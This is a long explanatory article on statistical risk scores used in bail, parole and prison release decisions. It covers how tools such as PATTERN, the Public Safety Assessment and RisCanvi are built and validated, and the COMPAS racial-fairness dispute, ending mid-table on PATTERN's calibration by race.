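# Risk Scores and the Return of Freedom: How Algorithms Judge Whether People in Custody Can Be Released

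## What do bail, parole and release decisions ask about a person?

A risk assessment tool is a fixed procedure that uses facts about a person to estimate the chance of a future event, such as a new arrest. Judges, prison staff and parole boards in the United States and several other countries consult these tools when deciding whether to release someone from custody. With most of the tools, an official or a computer fills in a form about the person's age, criminal record and circumstances, adds up the points and reads off a risk level.

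How useful that estimate is depends on whether the official wants to know if the person has changed, is likely to offend, or has been punished enough. These three questions are easy to confuse.

One answer can support release while another supports keeping the person in custody. A man of seventy who robbed banks at thirty, regrets none of it and can no longer climb stairs has not reformed, but he is unlikely to rob another bank. A man of twenty-two who has left his gang and finished every course the prison offers may have changed a great deal, but he still belongs to an age group with a high rate of rearrest. No forecast about either man can settle whether eight years is enough for an armed robbery, because that depends on what the crime deserves.

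Each question also needs its own kind of evidence. Showing change requires observing the same person at two different times, while estimating risk requires comparing the person with similar people who have already been released. Change and risk are linked. *The Prison Journal* article *Philosophies and Decision Making in Parole Board Members* describes release upon achieved rehabilitation as a key function of parole boards, on the reasoning that a rehabilitated person is less likely to reoffend. But a low risk score doesn't show that a person has been rehabilitated, since it may reflect only that they have a short criminal record and have turned 40.

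### Who decides what

The first of these decisions is bail, when a judge or magistrate decides, often within a day or two of an arrest, whether the person waits for trial at home or in jail. The law presumes these defendants innocent. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) puts pretrial detention at roughly 20% of everyone behind bars in the United States. The judge has to predict whether the defendant will come back to court and stay out of trouble until the case ends, usually a period of weeks or months. The judge does not ask whether the defendant has reformed, since there has been no sentence to reform during. Research on bail therefore tests prediction but not whether a score can register reform.

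Of these decisions, discretionary parole mixes the questions most. A board, whose members the governor usually appoints, decides whether someone who has served a minimum term may serve the rest in the community under supervision. California's standard covers only risk. According to the Prison Policy Initiative's *Release standards and guidelines for discretionary parole systems, 2025* (2025), a panel there must grant parole unless the person currently poses an unreasonable risk of danger to society. Alaska's standard covers the danger to the public, the person's rehabilitation and the seriousness of the crime. Wang (2025), in *Parole in Perspective*, compared the 35 states that still have discretionary parole for many or most prison sentences and found grant rates from 76% in Wyoming to 4% in South Carolina. States count hearings and grants differently, so the exact gap means little, but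 these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

Early release by credits needs much less judgment. The legislature fixes how many days a prisoner can earn, and prison staff record conduct and do the sums. The R Street Institute's *Beyond the Number* describes good time credits as a reward for good behaviour and compliance with prison rules; many states also give credits for finishing programmes. In most such schemes nobody has to form a view of the person's future at all. (US federal prisons are an exception: under a 2018 law, a risk score affects how many credits a person earns and whether they can use them.)

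Secure hospitals hold people whom a court has sent for treatment in connection with an offence, including people acquitted on grounds of insanity. Depending on the country and the type of order, a court, a tribunal, a minister or the responsible clinician decides on discharge. Officially, the decision depends on illness and danger, not punishment. In *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992) the US Supreme Court held that a state could not keep confining an insanity acquittee solely because he was dangerous once he was no longer mentally ill. Unusually, then, recovery from mental illness can be enough by itself for release.

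### From Illinois to everywhere

A scandal in Illinois brought statistical prediction into these decisions. In 1926 prisoners there killed a deputy warden during an escape, and police who searched his office found letters showing that he and other officials had been selling parole. The governor appointed a commission that included Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago who, according to Stevenson and Cox, had to sit in on a colleague's course to brush up on his statistics.

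*Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) describes how Burgess sorted the records of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons by 21 factors, such as type of offence, number of associates and nationality. A man received one point for each factor on which his category had a below-average rate of parole violation. Burgess then counted the violators at each total score. In the table he published in 1928, which covers 1,000 men, 1.5% of those with 16 or more points had violated parole, compared with 76% of those with two to four points.

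The spread is impressive, but only 68 men are at the top of the table and 25 at the bottom, which limits how much the table improves predictions. About 285 of the 1,000 men violated parole, so predicting success for every man would have produced about 285 mistakes. Predicting failure for the 110 men with six points or fewer, and success for the rest, would have produced about 243, an improvement of 15%. Burgess's table was typical. Schuessler reports that 22 published tables improved on a blanket prediction by an average of 16%.

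Almost every item in Burgess's table was already settled around the time of sentencing. Stevenson and Cox find one exception, the man's punishment record in prison, and conclude that the table cannot reasonably count as a measure of reform. They also trace it to eugenic criminology, the belief that crime comes mostly from inborn defect. Burgess belonged to the American Eugenics Society, and his factors included race and "social types" such as the hobo and the ne'er-do-well. The link to eugenics is more open to dispute, since historians have often placed the Chicago sociologists among the opponents of eugenic thinking, and Burgess himself wrote little about biology. But the point about reform depends only on the items in the table.

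Illinois began using the method in 1933 and was the only state to use such a tool until the 1960s. In 1972 the US Board of Parole, the federal body that became the US Parole Commission in 1976, began piloting explicit release guidelines, which came to be based on the Salient Factor Score. The 1977 version of the score had seven items and ran from 0 to 11, with higher scores indicating lower risk. Officials used a grid to combine the score with the severity of the offence. For one or two robberies, the 1979 grid gave a customary term of 24 to 36 months for a "very good" risk and 60 to 72 months for a "poor" one. Examiners could depart from the range if they gave written reasons.

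All seven items, from prior convictions to employment in the two years before prison, described the person's life before the sentence. The guidelines assumed good conduct in prison. The grid had rows for what punishment the person deserved and columns for risk, but nothing for how the person had changed since being sentenced.

The share of parole authorities using a risk assessment tool rose from 48% in a 1991 survey to 73% in 2008 and 90% (36 of 40) in 2015, according to *The Continuing Leverage of Releasing Authorities* (Ruhland, Rhine and colleagues, 2016). The four that reported using none in 2015 included Illinois and the US Parole Commission.

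### How much the original offence still counts

A parole board can consult a risk score without giving it much weight. Ruhland and colleagues asked parole board chairs to rank 17 factors by importance, and 29 did. The top three, in order, were the nature of the present offence, its severity and the prior criminal record, none of which a prisoner can change. Conduct in prison came fourth and the risk assessment fifth.

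Wang, who writes for an organisation that campaigns for wider release, examined parole statutes in 35 states and found that all of them require the board to consider the seriousness of the crime, the criminal history or both. Only about half mention conduct or accomplishments in prison. Six boards must also consider whether release would "depreciate" or "diminish" the seriousness of the offence, which is a question about punishment. Boards whose guidelines produce a recommendation can ignore it. In Alabama and West Virginia, the share of applicants granted parole was far below the recommended share in every month that Wang examined.

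In a New York sample, the Vera Institute of Justice's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* found that commissioners' written reasons cited only the original crime in 60% of denials, and the crime together with public safety concerns in another 30%. Those concerns often contradicted the prison department's own risk tool. The focus on the crime comes partly from the law. As Gebriel and Ndiaye (2026) point out in *They Just Denied Me*, New York allows discretionary parole only if release "will not so deprecate the seriousness" of the crime, so a commissioner who cites the crime is applying the law. But applicants are still denied for what a woman formerly imprisoned in Missouri described to Gebriel and Ndiaye as "the only thing I cannot change."

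In *Parole Decision-Making and Empirical Practice*, a survey of paroling authorities in the United States and Canada, respondents claimed to give equal consideration to all the information before them. This is hard to reconcile with the chairs' rankings or the New York denials. Written reasons are probably a better guide to what decides a case than these answers, though boards may write down the reason that is easiest to defend. Either way, a denial of parole is poor evidence that the applicant is dangerous or unreformed, because the board may just have thought the sentence too short.

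### What counts as reoffending

Recidivism means reoffending after release. Many crimes never come to light, so researchers can't measure it directly and instead count rearrests, reconvictions or returns to prison. Counting rearrests captures the most events, but it includes arrests of people who did nothing wrong and depends heavily on where police look for crime. Reconviction requires proof but misses crimes that never reach a verdict. Return to prison leaves out convictions that end in a fine or probation, but often includes people who committed no new crime and only broke a parole rule, such as by missing appointments.

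The definition of failure can change the measured success rate considerably. Researchers at the US Parole Commission checked the Salient Factor Score against two definitions of failure within two years of release. Both counted parole violators who were sent back to prison. One counted a new arrest only if it led to a conviction and at least 60 days in custody, while the other counted any new arrest. The broader definition gave a consistently lower success rate for the same people and the same behaviour.

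Identical failure rates can mislead readers when they count different outcomes. An opinion piece in CalMatters (2026) gives a three-year failure rate of 3% for people released by California's parole board. Gebriel and Ndiaye also give 3% over three years, for people who became eligible for parole under a 2021 reform in Mississippi. But the California figure counts new convictions, while the Mississippi figure counts returns to prison on a new sentence, so a released person who is convicted of shoplifting and gets probation would count as a failure only in the California figure.

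### One hundred imaginary people

Suppose a prison releases 100 people whom a tool has sorted into three bands, and researchers follow all of them for two years.

| Band | Predicted risk | People | Reoffended | Did not reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15% | 40 | 6 | 34 |
| Medium | 30% | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| High | 60% | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| All | | 100 | 30 | 70 |

The *base rate* is the share of the whole group that has the predicted outcome, here 30%.

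*Calibration* is agreement between predicted and observed rates. This tool is perfectly calibrated. It gave people in the low band a 15% risk, and 6 of the 40 (15%) reoffended. The rates also match in the other two bands. But calibration alone is not enough, because a tool that gave all 100 people a 30% risk would also be perfectly calibrated and would not help tell them apart.

The *AUC* ("area under the curve") measures how well a tool tells reoffenders from non-reoffenders. It is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scored higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, with a tie counting as half. There are 30 × 70 = 2,100 such pairs. The reoffender is in the higher band in 1,152 of them, and the two share a band in 636, so the AUC is (1,152 + 636/2) / 2,100, or 0.70. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it would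 stay at 0.70 if the tool doubled every predicted risk in the low and medium bands and gave the high band 90%, even though the calibration would be very poor.

The remaining measures need a *cut point*, the score at which one risk level ends and the next begins. Suppose officials treat only the high band as "higher risk".

- The *false positive rate* is the share of people who would not reoffend whom the tool rates as higher risk: 8 of 70, or 11%.
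- The *false negative rate* is the share of people who would reoffend whom the tool does not rate as higher risk: 18 of 30, or 60%.
- The *positive predictive value* is the share of people rated higher risk who do reoffend: 12 of 20, also 60%.

The two 60% figures match by coincidence, since one is a share of the reoffenders and the other is a share of the people rated high. Mixing up the denominators is the most common mistake with these measures. In this example, 11% of the people who did not reoffend were rated high, while 40% of the people rated high did not reoffend. Defenders of the tool tend to quote the 11%, and critics tend to quote the 40%.

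Moving the cut point changes all three figures, even though the tool, its AUC and the 100 people stay the same. If officials count the medium band as higher risk too, the false negative rate drops from 60% to 20%, because the tool now misses only 6 of the 30 reoffenders. The false positive rate rises from 11% to 51%, and the positive predictive value falls from 60% to 40%.

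## How is a release score built?

Developers build most release scores in six steps. They choose an outcome to predict, collect records of past releases, fit a weight to each fact about the people released, round the weights to whole points, add up the points and set the cut points. Fitting the weights is mostly statistics, and adding the points is arithmetic. The other four steps require choices that data alone can't determine.

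PATTERN (the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs) is a good example because much of its construction is public. The US Federal Bureau of Prisons uses it on the people in its custody. Congress ordered the tool in the First Step Act of 2018, which also required the Justice Department to re-test it every year and publish the results. Version 1.3 took effect in May 2022 and was still the latest in January 2026, according to *Federal Prisons*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

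### The outcome and the records

PATTERN predicts two outcomes. General recidivism is any rearrest or return to federal prison within three years of release, excluding traffic offences other than drunk or drugged driving. Violent recidivism is a rearrest for a suspected act of violence in the same period. The developers fitted separate weights for men and women, which makes four scales.

PATTERN's developers chose to predict arrests, but the available data limited their alternatives. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), the bureau announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 to produce a usable measure of reconviction. Until that measure exists, nobody can build or test a version of PATTERN that predicts reconviction.

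The developers also had to decide whose records to use. The Department of Justice's *First Step Act of 2018 Risk and Needs Assessment System* gives a good reason not to borrow a tool built on state prisoners' records. If state prisons hold more people with very violent pasts, a violent past will be a stronger predictor there, and the tool will give it too much weight in federal prisons.

The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) describes how outside consultants assembled the records for version 1.3. They started with 283,139 releases between fiscal years 2009 and 2015, which already excluded people due for deportation. They then removed 42 people who had died during the follow-up and a much larger group, mostly people admitted before September 2006, when the bureau recorded several items differently. This left 224,967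 releases. The consultants fitted the weights on the 150,592 releases from 2009 to 2013 and kept the remaining 74,375 to test the weights on records that had not been used to set them.

### From weights to points

The fitting method, boosted regression, builds a model over many rounds, keeping items that improve the prediction and dropping the rest. It produces a coefficient for each item on each scale. On the men's general scale, the coefficients are 0.08 for criminal history, 0.07 for age and 0.01 for education.

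The consultants multiplied these by 100 to get points. Age has six bands, from over 60 down to under 26, and each younger band adds 7 points, so a man of 25 gets 35 points for age and a man of 61 gets none. The steps are equal because the model treats the bands as a count from 0 to 5. Turning 30 therefore lowers a man's score by the same 7 points as turning 61, even if the actual change in risk differs.

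Ten of the coefficients across PATTERN's four scales were 0.005 or smaller, and ordinary rounding would have turned nearly all of them into zero. The consultants, following the original developers, rounded them up to 0.01 to keep the items in the tool. All ten belong to items that can change in prison, such as education, courses and discipline. On the men's violent scale, the number of incident reports had a coefficient of 0.001, so rounding up multiplied its weight by ten. These items add few points, but some of the credit PATTERN gives for conduct in prison comes from the decision to keep them rather than from the strength of the evidence.

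Mistakes at this stage can also change people's risk levels. The data behind version 1.2 had counted courses started as courses completed, and each day of work in the prison factories as a separate work programme. When the consultants corrected these and other errors, 37 of 60 weights changed, and about 11% of men and 10% of women in custody moved to a different risk level. Separately, staff were filling in the forms and adding up the scores by hand, and for more than 20% of people the level they recorded differed from the one a computer calculated using the same rules. The bureau automated the scoring in August 2021.

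### Static and dynamic factors

A *static factor* is one the person cannot change, such as age at first arrest. A *dynamic factor* is one that can change during custody, such as recent misconduct or a completed course. GAO counts 4 static and 11 dynamic factors in PATTERN, which makes the score seem to depend mostly on what people do in prison.

The count of eleven dynamic items is misleading. Only nine of the fifteen items record education, treatment, work, payments or discipline in custody. The other two of the eleven are most likely the histories of violence and escape attempts, where points can fall simply because more time has passed since the last incident. Current age counts as static, although it changes every year and can lower the score considerably.

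The number of items is also a poor guide to their weight. Possible scores on the men's general scale run from -22 to 109, a range of 131 points. Criminal history accounts for 40 of those points and age for 35. The eight items that cover custody account for 33 together, and not all of those are available to everyone. A man with no drug problem gets 6 points off on arrival, while a man who has one and completes the residential treatment programme gets only 4.

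### One man, scored twice

Suppose a man enters federal prison at 29 for selling drugs. He has five criminal history points, a count based on his earlier sentences, and was in a minor fight four years earlier. Over the next three years he earns a high school equivalency certificate and finishes non-residential drug treatment, three other courses and one work programme. He also receives one minor incident report in his first year. Anyone can work out his score from the published point table, or from the form in the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *Male PATTERN Risk Scoring*. Items left out of the table below, such as escapes and sex offences, add zero points both times he is scored.

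| Item | At entry | Points | Three years later | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 29 | 28 | 32 | 21 |
| Criminal history | 5 points | 16 | 5 points | 16 |
| Last violence | Minor, 4 years ago | 5 | Minor, 7 years ago | 3 |
| Education | No diploma, not enrolled | 0 | Equivalency certificate | -2 |
| Drug treatment | Needed, not done | 0 | Non-residential, done | -2 |
| Incident reports | None | 0 | One | 1 |
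| Courses completed | None | 0 | Three | -6 |
| Work programmes | None | 0 | One | -1 |
| **Total** | | **49** | | **30** |

On this scale, scores up to 5 are minimum risk, 6 to 39 low, 40 to 54 medium and 55 or more high, so he has moved from medium to low. Of the 19 points he lost, 9 came from the passing of time: 7 for turning 30 and 2 because the fight is now further in the past. The other 10 came from what he did, with 11 points off for study, treatment and work and 1 point back for the incident report. (The work point is the easiest to earn, since a single day in the prison factories counts as a completed programme.)

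On the violent scale, the same facts give him 32 points at entry, which is high risk, and 19 three years later, which is low. The bureau uses the worse of the two levels, so overall he has gone from high to low. He needed both time and effort to get there. If he had stayed out of trouble for three years but completed nothing, he would have had 40 points on the general scale, one too many for low risk. If he had done everything else but no time had passed, his violent score would have been 27, which is medium.

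The age bands also affect how far a score falls. A man who entered at 31 with the same record would have started with 42 points and also finished with 30. His score would have fallen by 12 points instead of 19 for the same conduct, because he had already turned 30 when he was first scored.

### Where the lines go

The cutoffs of 5, 39 and 54 did not come from a formula. The consultants had first chosen 11, 32 and 44 to keep the share of prisoners at each risk level, and their recidivism rates, close to those of the previous version. Reports on earlier versions had explained the cutoffs as multiples of the base rate, with high risk, for instance, starting at one and a half times the average. But the consultants noticed that the multiples had changed between versions while the shares had stayed much the same, and they concluded that the earlier cutoffs had been chosen to produce those shares.

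The attorney general then moved the lines between risk levels on the general scale. The Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022) gives three reasons: to let more people earn time credits towards early release, to reduce racial disparities in the risk levels, and to keep protecting the public. With the new lines, the share of men rated minimum or low risk on the general scale rose from 44.0% to 55.2%. It rose from 31.7% to 43.1% among Black men and from 55.7% to 65.2% among white men. The attorney general left the lines on the violent scales unchanged, as a check on who could benefit.

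A man with 36 points is medium risk under the consultants' cutoffs and low risk under the attorney general's, though his estimated chance of rearrest is the same. Changing the cutoffs may well have been right, but that depends on how much risk is acceptable and who bears the burden of caution, which can't be determined by regression.

### A bail score that leaves the policy to the county

The *Public Safety Assessment*, which dozens of US jurisdictions give to judges deciding on bail, keeps prediction and policy more separate. It uses nine facts, the person's age and eight about the current charge and criminal record, all of which can be collected without an interview. It excludes housing, employment, mental health and drug use. Christopher Lowenkamp, quoted by Stanford Law School (2019), said that the weights came from a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes,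 and that the developers then simplified them to make scoring easier.

Earlier bail tools combined the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest into one number, according to *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*. The Public Safety Assessment gives one score from 1 to 6 for missing court, another for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. Separating the risks is useful because a text message may help someone who forgets court dates but is unlikely to stop someone from committing burglary.

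Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) uses tables to assign points for a person's age, charges and record, then converts the totals to scores out of 6. Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old for shoplifting while he has another charge pending. He has one earlier misdemeanour conviction and missed one court date last year. For the risk of a new arrest, he gets 2 points for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date. Those 7 points convert to a score of 5. He scores 4 for the risk of missing court and gets no violence flag. The pending charge adds the most points to his new-arrest total, although he has not been convicted of it.

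Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits courts from combining the three results or calculating them by hand, and requires every report to show the person's answers on all nine factors.

Each jurisdiction turns the scores into a recommendation using its own matrix, which matches combinations of scores to release conditions. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes the matrix as the place where local circumstances and values come in, while the scores are calculated the same way everywhere. The 21-year-old could therefore get a recommendation of simple release in one county and of close supervision in the next, with identical scores. The paper also points out that risk scores in general estimate what will happen if nobody intervenes, whereas a judge choosing between bail conditions needs to know what difference each condition would make.

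### More items and more judgment in Catalonia

Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Its developers used statistical tests and expert advice to choose 43 items from a pool of more than 100, then fitted the weights by logistic regression. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) lists 20 of the items as static and 23 as dynamic. Cut points divide the results into low, medium and high risk. Prison staff, including psychologists and social workers, can overrule the level if they give reasons.

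RisCanvi covers much more of a person's life and character than PATTERN does. Its static items include childhood maladjustment and a family history of crime, and its dynamic items include hostility, criminal friendships and the lack of a viable plan for the future. The dynamic items may well be better evidence of whether someone has changed than a count of courses, but an assessor has to judge them, and two assessors may disagree about whether a man is hostile.

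The list also shows that "dynamic" is a loose term. The distance between a prisoner's home and the prison counts as dynamic in RisCanvi, although the prisoner usually has little control over it. Disciplinary files count as static in RisCanvi, while incident reports count as dynamic in PATTERN.

RisCanvi defines recidivism more strictly than PATTERN does, counting a person as a recidivist only if they commit a new crime and enter prison for it within five years of release. These records are hard to compile because someone who returns to prison may be serving a sentence for a crime committed before the first term, so officials have to check the cases against a complicated set of legal rules. Partly for this reason, RisCanvi's current weights are based on only about 1,000 releases.

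The weights also don't guarantee that progress lowers the score. A regression is fitted only to match the data as closely as possible, and with 43 overlapping items and so few cases, a worse answer on one item can easily lower the score. Singh and Castillo used an algorithm to label about 17,500 releases and built alternative scores in which a worse answer could never do this. They ended up with 78 scoring rules that had similar error rates but often quite different weights. When they applied all 78 to people released in 2019, the rules agreed on nearly 70% of them. For the rest, the prediction depended on the rule. Even the most statistical step therefore leaves a choice, and Singh and Castillo suggest favouring the prisoner by using the lowest score.

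### Judgment without a sum

Clinicians who advise on discharge from secure hospitals often use *structured professional judgment*, in which an assessor works through a fixed list of risk factors without adding them up. The best-known example is the HCR-20, a guide to assessing the risk of violence. Ten of its 20 factors are historical, such as past violence and serious mental disorder. Five are clinical, such as current symptoms and insight into the illness, and five concern the future, including where the person will live and how they are likely to cope with stress.

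In the current version, the assessor first rates each factor as present, partly present or absent, and then decides how relevant it is to the person being assessed. The assessor next explains in writing why the person has been violent before, describes the situations in which it could happen again, and makes a plan for preventing them. The assessor rates the risk as low, moderate or high only after completing these steps. The manual sets no cut point, so a patient with few risk factors can still get a high rating if, for example, he has named the neighbour he intends to attack.

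This freedom lets the assessor respond to facts that are too rare or too personal for any regression to have learned from. It also means that two competent assessors can reach different conclusions from the same 20 ratings. The Department of Justice argues that subjective professional judgment is harder to test and improve than a scale, and generally predicts reoffending less well. A fixed list removes some of that subjectivity, though, by making every assessor consider the same things. Researchers can still compare how many patients rated low, moderate and high later became violent. But the rating has no percentage attached, so they cannot check its calibration as they could for a tool that predicts a 30% risk.

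## How accurate are the scores, and for whom?

The National Institute of Justice published the latest annual test of PATTERN in August 2024. It covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in fiscal 2019, including 35,136 men. Consultants calculated each person's scores from old records, then checked who reoffended within three years, using PATTERN's definitions of general and violent reoffending.

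Scores from each person's last assessment before release had an AUC of 0.775 for men and 0.776 for women on the general scales, and 0.770 for men and 0.745 for women on the violent scales. This means that a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender about three times out of four. Reoffending also rose with each risk level.

| Risk level | Men, general | Men, violent | Women, general | Women, violent |
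|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 9.6% | 1.5% | 7.4% | 1.9% |
| Low | 31.4% | 10.3% | 33.7% | 7.3% |
| Medium | 58.9% | 21.1% | 55.8% | 17.1% |
| High | 77.5% | 38.7% | 69.7% | 21.4% |

Men in the high level of the general scale were eight times as likely to reoffend as men in the minimum level. But the names of the levels can be misleading. Nearly one in three men at "low" risk were arrested again or returned to prison, and most men at "high" risk of violence were not arrested for violence in the three years.

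The bureau also sorts people into a lower-risk group (minimum and low) and a higher-risk group (medium and high). Predicting that every man in the higher group on the general scale would reoffend, and that no man in the lower group would, would have been right for 70.5% of the men. Predicting that no man would reoffend would have been right for 53.2%. PATTERN therefore makes 37% fewer mistakes than that blanket prediction, compared with 15% fewer for Burgess's 1928 table. Part of that improvement is easy to get, because nearly half of the men reoffended and a blanket prediction is wrong most often when the split is close to even.

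Everyone in this test left prison before January 2020, when the Federal Bureau of Prisons began using PATTERN, so the results show how well the score would have worked. The next test was due to cover fiscal 2020 and include the first people staff had scored before release. It had not appeared by January 2026, when the bureau still listed the August 2024 report as its latest on PATTERN.

### Why rare crimes produce so many false alarms

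PATTERN ranks men about as well for violence as for reoffending in general, but most of the men it placed in the higher-risk group for violence were not arrested for violence within three years. Of the 16,018 men in that group, 32% were. On the general scale, 68% of the higher-risk group reoffended.

Most of the difference comes from the base rates. Of 100 typical men released in 2019, about 47 will reoffend in some way. The general scale puts 33 of them in its higher-risk group, along with 15 of the other 53, so about two in three of its warnings are right. Only 19 of the 100 will be arrested for violence. The violent scale flags 15 of those 19, a slightly higher share than the general scale manages, but it also flags 31 of the other 81. Two in three of its warnings are wrong, mainly because there are so many more men it can wrongly flag.

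Treating those warnings as predictions would produce 12,335 mistakes about the 35,136 men. Predicting that no man would be arrested for violence would produce 6,655, about half as many. The scale is still informative, since men in the higher-risk group were arrested for violence at four times the rate of men in the lower-risk group, but it doesn't show that a particular man will probably be violent.

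The *likelihood ratio* of a warning makes this easier to compare across tools. It is the share of reoffenders the tool flags divided by the share of non-reoffenders it flags. For men on PATTERN's violent scale, it is 78% divided by 38%, or about 2. The odds that a flagged person will reoffend are the odds for the whole group multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 2 turns odds of 19 to 81 into 38 to 81.

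Bail decisions are even harder, because the follow-up is shorter and violence is rarer. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) puts the typical rate of violent rearrest before trial at 2% to 5%. At 5%, 19 people will not be rearrested for every one who will, so a warning needs a likelihood ratio of 19 to be right even half the time. At 2%, the required ratio is 49. Warnings from COMPAS, a commercial tool that many US courts have used, fall far short of these ratios. With a ratio of 2 and a rearrest rate of 5%, about one warning in ten is right.

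Raising the cut point reduces false alarms but misses more reoffenders, and PATTERN's violent scale for women does badly on both. Only 285 of the 5,157 women were arrested for violence. The scale put 389 women in its higher-risk group, but 320 of them were not arrested for violence, and it missed 216 of the 285 who were.

### When the ranking holds but the percentages do not

A score's percentages can also become wrong while its AUC stays steady, if how often people reoffend overall changes. PATTERN's ranking has held up fairly well so far. In 2021, the National Institute of Justice reported AUCs between 0.75 and 0.79 for earlier releases, close to those for 2019, but steady AUCs don't show whether the percentages are still accurate.

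Such changes can be large. In Catalonia, Singh and Castillo found that 44% of the people released from prison between 2010 and 2014 reoffended within five years, compared with 29% of those released in 2019. Suppose a tool fitted to the earlier releases gives a man released in 2019 a 50% risk of reoffending. If everyone's odds fell in line with the overall rate, his real risk was about one in three. The tool would still rank him correctly against everyone else, but a parole board that relied on the 50% would overestimate his risk.

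The same score can also correspond to different reoffense rates for different groups in one place. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the technical companion to a news investigation, estimated that 61.2% of men with high COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. The company that made COMPAS offered a separate version for women, but the county did not use it.

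Statisticians can correct the percentages by rescaling the scores against newer outcomes. This takes time, since a tool that predicts five years ahead needs at least five years of follow-up data. Rescaling also doesn't fix the false alarms. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* proves that any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores also preserves the likelihood ratio at every cut point. After rescaling, a tool may correctly give a defendant a 10% risk of violence instead of 40%, but it is no better at distinguishing defendants who will commit violence from those who won't.

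### The COMPAS dispute

Broward County used COMPAS mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) describes two people arrested there. An 18-year-old Black woman and a friend had tried to ride off on a child's bicycle and scooter, worth $80 together. Her record consisted of juvenile misdemeanours, and COMPAS scored her 8 out of 10, or high risk. A 41-year-old white man had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools. He had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, and COMPAS scored him 3, or low risk. Two years later, she had no new charges and he was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

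The two cases prove little by themselves. ProPublica estimated that COMPAS put about a third of such pairs in the wrong order, so a reporter could find many examples whether or not the tool was biased. The main evidence for bias comes from the records of 7,214 defendants. ProPublica followed them for two years and counted both medium and high scores as higher risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
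|---|---|---|
| Base rate: reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: low risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value: reoffended, among those at higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica focused on the two middle rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score.

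Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, pointed to the last row. A judge who sees a higher-risk score needs to know how often people with that score reoffend, and that rate was about the same for both races. If anything, the score slightly understated the risk for Black defendants, who reoffended at higher rates than white defendants in every risk category. Northpointe's researchers also objected to comparing false positive rates between groups that reoffend at different rates.

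*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a re-analysis by Matias Barenstein, showed that ProPublica's data included too many reoffenders because ProPublica had applied its two-year cutoff only to people who did not reoffend. Correcting the error lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes the predictive values. The false positive and false negative rates barely change, so the disparity that ProPublica reported remains.

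### Why the two tests conflict

Both sides were right about their own figures, and simple arithmetic explains how. Call the base rate *p*, the positive predictive value PPV, and the false positive and false negative rates FPR and FNR. In a group of *N* people, *pN* will reoffend. The tool flags a share (1 − FNR) of them, so the number of correct warnings is

pN × (1 − FNR).

The PPV is the share of all warnings that are correct. For every correct warning there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, and the number of false warnings is

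pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

The false positive rate is this number divided by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who will not reoffend. *N* cancels, which leaves

**FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).**

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this formula in 2017, in response to the COMPAS dispute. It holds regardless of how the tool works or why people reoffend, so it applies to judges and parole boards as much as to software. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people, and that 50% of group A and 30% of group B will reoffend.

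| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correct warnings (70% of reoffenders) | 350 | 210 |
| All warnings (70% of them correct) | 500 | 300 |
| False warnings | 150 | 90 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| **False positive rate** | **30%** | **13%** |

In both groups, 70% of the tool's warnings are correct (a positive predictive value, or PPV, of 0.7), and the tool catches 70% of reoffenders. But people in group A who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to get a warning as those in group B. The tool could lower group A's false positive rate to 13% and keep its PPV at 0.7, but only by missing 70% of the group's reoffenders instead of 30%. Unless the two groups reoffend at the same rate or the warnings are never wrong, the groups must differ in at least one of PPV, false positive rate and the share of reoffenders missed.

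A gap in false positive rates is therefore weak evidence that a tool treats the same facts differently by race. The gap still burdens innocent people in group A, who face a higher chance of detention because of what other members of the group do, and the formula doesn't justify that burden to them. The formula also takes the base rates as given. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, a difference in arrests overstates the difference in behaviour, and Northpointe's test contains the same error.

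### PATTERN fails the easier test

The formula doesn't answer every complaint about racial disparities in risk scores, though people sometimes use it that way. It doesn't work as a defence of PATTERN's general scales, where the same score corresponds to different reoffending rates for different groups. The raw counts for men in the National Institute of Justice's 2019 data give the following rates of reoffending within three years.

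| Men, general scale | Minimum | Low | Medium | High | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 12% | 32% | 63% | 80% | 19% |
| Black | 7% | 30% | 55% | 76% | 41% |
| Hispanic | 7% | 31% | 58% | 76% | 23% |
| Asian | 3% | 20% | 53% | 80% | 12% |
| Native American | 12% | 56% | 78% | 87% | 41% |

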